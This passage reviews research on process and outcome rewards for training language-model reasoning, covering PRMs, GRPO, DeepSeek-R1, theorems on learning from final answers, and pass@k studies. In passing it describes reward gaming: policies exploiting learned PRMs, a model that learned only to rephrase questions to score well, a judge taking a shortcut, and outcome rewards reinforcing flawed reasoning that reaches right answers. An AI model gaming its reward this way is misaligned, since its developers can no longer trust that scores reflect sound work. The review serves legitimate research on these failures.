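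AP exams test college-level courses taken in American high schools, and the AMC is a mathematics competition. The PRM's overall lead over the ORM is about 21 questions. The ORM did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams, and beat voting overall only because it did better on the AMC problems.

These large reward models differed in their training data as well as their labels. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger than the PRM's, which consisted mostly of convincing wrong solutions. The answer check also gave the ORM positive labels for solutions with flawed reasoning but correct final answers, which might hurt any reward model.

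The small-scale experiment removes these differences because its reward models differ only in their training labels. The researchers varied the amount of data from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, trained three models for each condition, and had the models choose from 500 solutions. Models trained on the large PRM's step labels did best at every amount of data. Those trained on its single verdicts on whole solutions came second, and those trained on answer checks came last. So solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning do make an ORM worse, but a PRM still has an advantage when the large PRM labels the ORM's training solutions.

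That remaining advantage comes entirely from wrong solutions. If a solution is sound, a verdict of "correct" already implies that every step is correct. If it is wrong, the step labels also show where the first mistake is. Lightman and colleagues argue that this matters most on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains an error and hearing so again teaches little. Suppose that 90% of solutions are wrong and that the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps. In the units of information theory, a verdict of "wrong" carries

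$$-\log_2 0.9\approx 0.15\ \text{bits},$$

while the location of the mistake adds

$$\log_2 10\approx 3.3\ \text{bits}.$$

Lightman and colleagues think that the amount of supervision explains most of the disagreement with the 2022 study. In their small-scale results, a little step supervision works about as well as a lot of answer supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. Step supervision works better when both kinds are plentiful. This explanation fits the results for reward models well, but it doesn't settle whether a policy trained on step scores would improve by a similar amount.

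### The turn to final-answer rewards

The best-known result in reasoning training since then used no step grades. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which was trained from the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO, without first learning to imitate reasoning traces. The model received one reward for a correct answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

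Training ran for 10,400 updates. Each update used 32 questions with 16 samples per question, so the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem. Majority voting over 16 samples raised this to 86.7%. The solutions became much longer as the model learned to check its work and try other approaches, but they were hard to read.

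This gain is far larger than any that researchers have reported from step grades. It shows that final-answer rewards can be enough for a large model with plenty of hard problems. But there was no matching run with step rewards, so the result doesn't show how much adding step grades would have helped or hurt the same model.

DeepSeek's researchers had tried PRMs early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them:

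- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people cannot label enough steps.
- A policy trained against a learned PRM will inevitably find ways to game it. Retraining the PRM takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

The objection that steps are hard to define is weaker in mathematics, where a model can learn to write one step per line, as Lightman and colleagues' model did. ORMs can also be gamed, and the researchers used neither kind of learned reward model for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. They agreed that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions, which fits the earlier results, but found that in large-scale training the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. They report no accuracy figures for these attempts and say that their failures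 don't prove that PRMs can't work.

R1-Zero's success also depended on scale. The same team's early runs with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. A 32-billion-parameter model scored higher on every benchmark in the comparison when it was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions than when it was trained with final-answer rewards for more than 10,000 updates. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with final-answer rewards.

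### Adding step scores to the answer reward

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to add step scores to final-answer rewards. Step scores have the clearest potential to help on hard problems, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sample is wrong. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, the probability that eight samples all fail is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. *VeriGate* measured how often this happens with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Before training, more than 40% of MATH problems and about 80% of problems in a harder set, DAPO-MATH, had no sample that earned a reward. One pass through the data lowered these shares by less than six percentage points.

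*VeriGate* uses PRM scores only on problems where every sample is wrong, and uses the answer check on the rest. Compared with training on answers alone, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. However, the PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH, so the method relies on PRM scores for hard problems, where they are least reliable.

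Whether step scores help can depend on how they enter the training update. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight samples per problem and averaged the results over ten runs. Final-answer rewards alone gave 68.4% on MATH-500. Adding a process reward model's scores directly gave 67.8%, while adding them after one correction gave 74.9%. Training on final-answer rewards alone with 16 samples per problem gave 69.7%.

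The correction concerns solutions with wrong answers. A PRM often scores these fairly high because most of their steps look sensible, and a directly added score then becomes a bonus for being wrong. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract the average score of the wrong solutions to the same problem:

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{answer}}+\lambda\tilde S_i,\qquad \tilde S_i=\begin{cases}S_i & \text{if the answer is right}\\ S_i-\bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

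Here $A_i^{\text{answer}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage, $S_i$ is the PRM's score for the whole solution, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that score. In one example, the model had to maximise a ratio in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, when the maximum is about 0.81. The PRM scored this tidy but wrong argument 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average score of wrong solutions to that problem, left a bonus of only 0.093. The PRM can still rank wrong solutions against each other, but their average bonus is now zero.

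With four samples per problem, four other ways of using the same kind of scores reached 60.9% to 65.7% on MATH-500, against 74.1% for the corrected method. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the corrected method reached 81.5% on MATH-500, against 77.3% for a baseline trained on answers alone, but it scored lower than that baseline on the 2023 AMC, 57.0% to 66.0%. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues leave the computation needed to run the PRM out of their efficiency figures, and acknowledge that it can add substantially to the computation training requires.

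A PRM can also replace the answer key. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three rewards and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 43.9% when trained with a ground-truth answer check and 44.1% with a PRM that simply marked each step and then gave an overall verdict. It averaged 47.4% with a PRM that first explained its judgment of each step, and this version beat the one trained with the answer check on all six benchmarks.

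In these runs, the reward was the PRM's final yes or no, so every token in a solution still got the same credit. The PRM's advantage may therefore have come from rejecting solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed steps, which an answer key accepts. It may also have come from greater knowledge, since the PRM had 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the policy, and had learned from the judgments of a 32-billion-parameter model. The plain PRM nearly tied with the answer check, which suggests that marking steps is not enough by itself and that the quality of the judging matters more.

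Other results from 2026 also suggest that grading the steps helps, but they are harder to interpret. In *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with process rewards solved 9.6% of AIME problems with one attempt, compared with 6.6% under ordinary GRPO, and took about half as many training steps. The method also scored highest on two other small models. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varies the mix of rewards on logic tasks. When only the final answer was rewarded, performance on abductive problems, which require reasoning back to an explanation, fell below that of the pre-trained model. Giving 20% of the weight to a match with the correct trace was enough to restore performance. However, the study's main scores require a verified trace as well as a right answer, which favours training on traces.

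### Counting the cost of the grader

A PRM takes computing power that could have gone into more samples or more updates. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, include this cost by dividing the training budget into three parts:

$$C_{\text{total}}=C_{\text{search}}+C_{\text{learning}}+C_{\text{reward}}$$

The compute budget covers writing solutions, updating the policy and computing rewards. Checking an answer takes almost no compute, while a 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) scoring a 3-billion-parameter policy uses a noticeable share of the budget. Wilhelm and Kao trained that policy 135 times at matched budgets, using the real PRM in 27 runs and rewards that take less compute in the rest.

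Under these conditions, the advantage of step scores nearly disappeared. The best run with final-answer rewards averaged 70.8% on GSM8K and MATH-500, and the best with the PRM averaged 71.4%, a difference of three questions across 250 problems from each set. The PRM-trained policy's reasoning didn't score higher either. A shared judge gave it at most 0.761 for reasoning quality, compared with 0.780 for a policy trained with a simple rule that gave partial credit for close answers and correct formatting.

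This is the most useful comparison for a developer with a fixed budget, but the runs used only two samples per problem, few random seeds, and a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. With two samples, both answers are often right or both wrong, so GRPO has no contrast to learn from. Wilhelm and Kao also picked the best of several settings for each reward, which makes a difference of three questions even less meaningful.

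All of these studies are limited to policies of at most 7 billion parameters, and many of the gains are on MATH-500 at accuracies between about 65% and 85%. R1-Zero had already reached 95.9% on that set with final-answer rewards. Step scores may help small models mainly by making up for how rarely those models find a right answer. If so, the benefit would shrink on the same problems as models improve. It could return on problems that even strong models usually fail, but experiments on small models can't show whether it would.

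### A ten-point gap in a very small model

One of the widest gaps in favour of step rewards comes from one of the smallest models. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO. They combined two rewards:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{steps}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{answer}}$$

A program computed both rewards. $R_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual final-answer reward. $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of the model's steps whose results match the calculations in GSM8K's human solution, with a penalty if the model writes more than 1.5 times as many steps as that solution. Accuracy in the table is measured on all 1,319 test problems, and the three trace measures on a sample of 45.

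| Reward | Accuracy | Trace validity | Share of matching steps | Deviation in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 6.49 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.49 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | | | |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | | | |
| Answer only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 0.77 | 3.64 |
| No training | 33.13% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.00 |

The ten-point lead for step rewards may come partly from the extra information in the human solutions rather than from grading steps. The step reward used a complete human solution to each problem, while the answer reward used only the final number. A policy rewarded for matching the human's intermediate results learns much of what it would learn by imitating the solutions. The study did not include the obvious control, which is to train a model to imitate the same solutions directly.

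The accuracy figures also come from single training runs. Accuracy at 10% steps fell below the result for answers alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the rewards conflict, but the drop could also be due to an unlucky run. The untrained model scored 33.13% when answering directly, without written steps, so some of the improvement over that score may come simply from writing out the reasoning.

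In Palandye and colleagues' results table, the step-only model had the lowest trace validity of the four models tested, 0.22 against 0.40 for the answer-only model, and its solutions deviated most from the reference length. It also had the smallest share of matching steps, even though its reward was meant to increase that share. These results contradict the abstract's claim that step-only training produced traces with higher step validity and lengths closer to the human solutions. The discussion of errors is consistent with the table, as Palandye and colleagues report that the step-only model often wrote long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves.

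On 45 questions, 0.22 and 0.40 correspond to 10 and 18 valid traces. A third of these questions need six or more steps, compared with about 11% of the full test set, so the sample contains more of the problems where a small model is likely to make mistakes. The counts are too small to establish that step rewards made the reasoning worse, but they do mean that the ten-point gain in accuracy can't be taken as evidence that the reasoning improved.

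## Can feedback on steps be recovered from final answers alone?

There would be no reason to pay for step grades if final answers already contained the same information. With thousands of solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was right, it might still be possible to work out which kinds of step cause failures. There is a theorem to this effect, and several groups have built step scorers from answer labels alone. But these methods mostly recover how much a step changes the chance of a right answer, and a false step can raise that chance, as the face-mask solution shows.

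### Learning from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two learners that study the same solutions, which an existing policy wrote in advance. One learner sees a reward for every step and the other sees only the total. They prove that the second learner needs no more data than the first, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. They do this by converting one kind of data into the other:

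1. Split the solutions, with their totals, into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the step-reward function whose sums best match the totals.
3. Use that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Give the second half to any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

Step 2 is ordinary least squares. With $s_h$ for the situation before step $h$, $a_h$ for the step itself, $R$ for the total, and $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of candidate reward functions, it picks

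$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{\text{solutions}}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2$$

Suppose that the algorithm in step 4 comes within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the best policy when it has step rewards. The policy $\hat\pi$ that it learns from the converted data then satisfies, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}+H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

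where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of solutions, and $C$ measures coverage. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant.

The second term arises from seeing only totals. It shrinks as data accumulate, but keeping it fixed while the number of steps doubles takes eight times as many solutions. A polynomial factor can therefore be large, since $20^3$ is 8,000. That is an upper limit, and the actual factor may be far lower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on the related problem of training a verifier, derives a gap of about $n/\log n$ for chains of $n$ steps and reports a measured ratio of 6.7 for 20-step chains. A gap of that size is consistent with the theorem and would still matter to anyone paying for the data.

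### Coverage

The constant $C$ describes how well the existing solutions cover what a new policy might do. It is the new policy's probability of reaching a given situation and step divided by the old policy's, taken at the situation and step where this ratio is largest.

Consider a task with ten steps and two options at each, where the situation is just the step number. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. At each step, the new policy's choice appears in half the data, so $C$ is 2. Its complete path appears, on average, in only one of every $2^{10}=1{,}024$ solutions. The theorem shows that coverage of single steps is enough to learn from totals, which is surprising because this would seem to require coverage of complete paths.

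The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same situation, so that any beginning can be combined with any ending. If the errors in the estimated rewards cancel in nearly all of these combinations, the errors must be about the same for every beginning and about the same for every ending. They therefore can't accumulate when a new policy recombines familiar steps.

The conversion recovers enough to choose a policy, but the rewards for individual steps can still be wrong. For example, if every solution earns 0.5 at its second step, a function that assigns that reward to the first step instead fits all the totals and ranks every policy correctly.

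### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards. With one point per valid line, the second learner would have to see a total of 1 out of 3 for the face-mask solution, but an answer key gives that solution full marks. Getting the totals that the theorem needs requires grading the lines first.

Alternatively, the reward can be for the right answer, so every step except the last gets a reward of zero. The assumption then holds, but the two learners receive practically the same data. The theorem is then about reaching right answers and doesn't show whether the steps are valid.

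Another assumption is that the set of candidate reward functions contains the true one, which is hard to verify for a neural network. The data must also cover every policy the algorithm might choose, although Jia and colleagues give a more cautious variant that only needs the data to cover the best policy.

Coverage is the biggest difficulty for language models. When a model writes a solution, its situation is the whole text so far, so two solutions that begin differently can never reach the same situation later. In the ten-step example, $C$ would rise from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models choosing one token at a time, step coverage essentially reduces to coverage of complete solutions. The comparison between the learners still holds, because learning from step rewards depends on the same coverage, but both guarantees may then require impossible amounts of data.

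The theorem also concerns a fixed dataset, while RLVR trains on solutions that the policy keeps generating. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the near-equivalence to that setting under a similar coverage condition. They also construct two-step problems where it fails, and learning from totals is much harder than learning from step rewards. If $d$ numbers describe the reward, step rewards require on the order of $d^2$ attempts, while totals require exponentially many in $d$. Fitting the reward function first, as the conversion does, can also leave an online learner stuck with a mistake that its new data never reveal.

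### Rewarding progress

The other main result in Jia and colleagues' paper concerns a learner who can finish a partial solution many times and check the answers, as in automatic step labelling. Two quantities come out of this. The Q-function is the chance of success after a step, if some policy $\mu$ finishes the solution. The advantage function is the change in that chance:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)=Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)-V^{\mu}(s_h)$$

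where $V^{\mu}$ is the chance before the step. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy is an optimal step reward, in the sense that maximising its sum leads to the same best policy as maximising the original reward. For written solutions this is easy to see. If $q_k$ is the chance of success after step $k$, then

$$(q_1-q_0)+(q_2-q_1)+\cdots+(q_K-q_{K-1})=q_K-q_0$$

The last value, $q_K$, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the advantages add up to the final-answer reward minus $q_0$, which depends only on the problem.

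Q-values don't cancel in this way, and adding them can favour the wrong policy. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, a learner first chooses route B or route C, for no reward, and then makes a second choice. On route B the second choice earns 1 or 0, and on route C it earns 2/3 or 1/2. The policy $\mu$ takes route B but would make the worse second choice on either route. The table is for a learner that makes the better second choice.

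| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner trained on Q-values picks route C and loses a third of the available reward. Route C gets credit at the first step for what $\mu$ would earn there, and again at the second step.

"Optimal" here still refers only to the final answer. Suppose a model finishes the face-mask problem correctly 80% of the time after line 1 and 99% of the time after line 2. Line 2 then receives +0.19 even though it is false.

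### Who should finish the solution?

If advantages add up to the answer reward, what use are they? Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, found that a policy gains nothing from being rewarded for its own advantages, because the standard training update already computes them implicitly. They therefore estimate progress with a different policy, called the prover, and train a process advantage verifier to predict the prover's advantages. The policy receives these predictions as step rewards in addition to its answer reward.

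Advantages are near zero when the prover is so weak that it fails after any step, or so strong that it succeeds after any step. One way to adjust the prover's strength is to give the policy $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them works, which raises the chance of success from $q$ to $1-(1-q)^K$. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 20% after another, the gap between the steps is 15 percentage points with one attempt, about 40 with four, and about 19 with 32. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, four attempts worked best.

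They then trained policies of 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Adding the prover's advantages raised accuracy by more than 6 points over the outcome reward alone, and training needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice for both policies. When they used Q-values from strong provers instead, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. Rephrasing scored well because a strong prover can still solve the problem afterwards.

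These gains don't conflict with the theory, which identifies the best policy but doesn't cover how quickly training finds it. Step advantages can reward a promising start even when the solution later fails. Setlur and colleagues also say explicitly that they are not grading whether steps are valid, and argue that a policy may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps before it finds the answer.

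### Step scores inside an outcome model

It is possible to skip the extra continuations as well. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), the outcome reward is a comparison between two language models, one in training and one fixed:

$$r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_{k}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid y_{<k})}$$

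Here $y_k$ is step $k$ of solution $y$, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training uses only answer labels and raises $r_\theta$ for solutions with right answers. But the logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its parts, so every step automatically gets a score of its own. This is called an implicit PRM. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after step $k$ is a kind of average of the outcome reward over everything the fixed model might write next:

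$$q_k=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le k}\big]$$

The equation holds for any weights $\theta$, trained or not, so it guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own outcome score, but not that either score is correct.

In practice, implicit PRMs are good at choosing answers. When picking among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, Yuan and colleagues' versions beat a PRM trained on continuation labels. Collecting those labels took about 39 times as much computation as training an ORM. Adding continuation labels to an implicit PRM did not improve it further. But Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) later tested, in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, whether an implicit PRM could find the first wrong step. After training on 197,000 solutions, it scored 41.5 on ProcessBench, while the same underlying model scored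 63.8 when simply asked to judge.

Scores from implicit reward models may depend too much on exact wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared these models with ones that compute the score through a separate output layer. When both kinds were trained with the same data, loss and language model, the implicit ones tended to generalise worse, notably when the tokens differed from those in training.

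### Judges that check the steps anyway

An ordinary ORM can also learn to check steps without being trained to. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. On 913 steps, its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77%.

Timing could explain part of that gap. If a solution goes wrong at step 5, the answer label also marks step 2 as a failure, which could not be predicted from step 2. But the researchers found similar results when they looked only at final steps, where nothing remains to be predicted. They attribute this to the model finding it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the correct answer for comparison, and warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

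Fan and colleagues turned this side effect into a training method. A language model reads a problem and a solution, reasons in writing, labels each step, and judges whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if that judgment is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. GRPO then reinforces the whole response. Training on just 3,200 solutions raised the ProcessBench scores of two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model from 63.8 to 77.7 and from 60.3 to 85.2. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues tested, which was trained on human labels, had scored 56.5, though it was built on a different model.

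Without the written thinking, the first version gained 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Better mathematical ability doesn't explain the improvement, since ordinary RLVR on solving problems left the same model at 62.8. Two annotators checked 60 of its judgments and found that it correctly located the first error in 47 and accurately explained it in 38.

This is the best evidence that answer labels can produce usable step feedback, but the prompt also told the model what makes a step valid. The model could already find many errors before training, so the labels improved an existing skill. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, verdicts on the answers improved quickly, but the step labels improved for a while and then got worse, apparently because the model had found a shortcut to the verdict. Better error-finding also did little to help with choosing answers. The version that gained 25 points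 on ProcessBench picked a right solution out of eight 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% before training.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Fan and colleagues give a bound that makes the dependence on the subject explicit. Let $Z$ be the judge's written thinking, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true verdict on the answer, $M$ what the model has worked out before it starts writing, and $p$ its error rate on verdicts. Then

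$$I(Z;Y\mid M)\ \ge\ H(D\mid M)-H_b(p)-H(D\mid Y,M)$$

The left side is the information the thinking carries about the steps. The three terms on the right are the initial uncertainty about the verdict, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, and the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if one knew every step label.

Suppose that the verdict is equally likely to be "right" or "wrong", which gives 1 bit of uncertainty, and that the judge errs 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. If the step labels predict the verdict with a 5% chance of error, the last term is 0.29 and the thinking must carry at least 0.24 bits of information about the steps. If that chance is 20%, the last term is 0.72, the right side is negative, and the bound guarantees nothing. The face-mask solution is a case where the step labels mispredict the verdict. It contains a false sentence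 but reaches the right answer, so a judge that spots the sentence and concludes that the answer must be wrong gets no reward.

Surprises are more common when models act as agents, using tools over many turns. A task can fail because the agent never looked something up or gave up too early, even if no single step is clearly wrong. On a benchmark of such tasks, training on verdicts improved three models' ability to locate the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, to at most 49.1%. For one model, accuracy on questions that require combining several documents fell from 56.8% to 53.6%.

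## Does rewarding correct answers teach correct reasoning?

A judge trained only on whether answers are correct can get better at finding wrong steps. A policy trained only on final answers might likewise get better at avoiding them, because sound reasoning is usually the most reliable way to reach a right answer. This seems to happen only partly. Final-answer rewards make sound solutions more common, but they also reward solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and they stop correcting those flaws once all the answers are right.

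### More attempts, fewer solved problems

Some researchers doubt that RLVR teaches new reasoning at all. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after RLVR. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts reaches the right answer, so a large k includes problems that a model solves only rarely. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks in the main comparison.

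In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Practised, 1 attempt | Practised, 256 attempts | New, 1 attempt | New, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
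| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

With one attempt per problem, training nearly tripled the share of new problems the model solved. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved about 43 fewer new problems than before, and also fewer of the problems it had trained on. Small changes in probability can have this effect. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training lowers that 1% to 0.1%, the chance drops to 23%.

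Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and doesn't teach it new ones. On the 2024 AIME, one trained model could solve 19 problems, while its base model could solve all 19 of those and four more. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers tested this on only two problems.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. But DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model, so its traces carry knowledge that a small model could not get from final-answer rewards. DeepSeek-R1 had also learned to reason through RLVR, so this compares learning from a strong teacher with learning without one.

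### Lucky answers

Pass@k gives credit for guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base and trained models each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one correct trace for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23 of its. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could guess without reasoning. They then found a correct trace for five of the base model's six problems, leaving out a seventh as ambiguous, and for four of the trained model's six.

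Such checks are difficult, and one of the base-model solutions they present as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 2 × 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both sums are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the solution subtracts the second from the first, and the final answer, 73, is right. The method is valid, but by the step-labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues this is a flawed-correct solution.

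### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the trace are correct. Suppose that a model writes $n$ solutions to a problem, of which $c$ have the right answer and $d$ have the right answer and a sound trace. Then

$$\text{Pass@}K=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}},\qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

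Each fraction is the probability that $K$ solutions drawn from the $n$ include no success. If two of ten solutions have the right answer and only one of those two has sound reasoning, Pass@5 is 78% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%. If neither does, CoT-Pass@5 is zero.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version other researchers had trained by RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up on ordinary Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised its answers.

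The stricter measure excludes solutions like one the base model gave to a problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, where the answer is 480. The model noted that a rhombus's diagonals bisect each other at right angles and concluded that the figure must be a square, which doesn't follow. It then placed the figure's centre on the curve and still arrived at 480.

The advantage did not appear in every test. The two models were close on MATH-500 and the 2023 AMC, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems. Wen and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. Further RLVR in mathematics gave it no clear gain at large K, even on the stricter measure. The evidence that RLVR teaches new mathematical reasoning therefore comes mainly from one pair of models on two 30-problem exams.

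It also depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter language model that read each trace three times. Wen and colleagues report results for traces that passed at least one reading, most readings, or all three. If the judge wrongly accepted 20% of flawed traces in each reading and its mistakes were independent, only 0.8% of flawed traces would pass all three. But the same model is likely to repeat its mistakes, so the true share is probably higher.

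The more attempts a model gets, the more likely the judge is to wrongly accept at least one. If a model writes 50 solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such solutions, there is a 92% chance that it accepts at least one. These errors would help a base model that guesses often, so they can't easily explain the trained model's lead. An overly strict judge could explain it, because the judge's instructions count missing steps as errors, which may penalise a base model that writes tersely. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this by reading hard problems on which the judge had rejected all of a model's few right answers, and they agreed with the rejections.

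Programming results depend less on a judge, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that RLVR raised Pass@K on most versions of the benchmark LiveCodeBench, even with 1,024 attempts, but Yue and colleagues, testing other models, found the same crossover as in mathematics. Guessing can't explain this disagreement, though differences in training might. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if training follows a curriculum.

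### Why answer rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a reward that ignores the trace can still improve it. Let $p$ be the share of a policy's traces that are sound, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. The average reward is

$$\mu=p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$$

Since each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are therefore

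$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{sound}]=\frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{unsound}]=\frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, sound traces get positive credit on average and unsound ones get negative credit. Wen and colleagues expect this condition to hold for most problems because pre-training has taught the model a good deal of logic.

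The size of the effect depends on the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the table, 30% of traces are sound, and a sound trace leads to the right answer 90% of the time.

| $\beta$ | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, unsound | Advantage of any right answer | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +1.00 | −0.43 | +1.20 | 34% |
| 0.85 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.40 | 69% |
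| 0.95 | −0.14 | +0.06 | +0.26 | 71% |

In the first row, unsound traces usually reach wrong answers, so training strongly favours sound ones. In the second row, unsound traces reach the correct answer almost as often as sound ones, so the preference nearly disappears. In the third row, unsound traces reach the correct answer more often, perhaps because the model has memorised the answer but makes errors when deriving it, so training favours unsound reasoning.

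The theorem is about averages, so individual flawed-correct solutions can still be rewarded. Even in the first row, every flawed-correct solution gets +1.20, the same as a sound solution with the right answer. Unsound reasoning loses probability only because most unsound traces end in wrong answers. Training would therefore make a flawed method more likely if it reliably led to the right answer.

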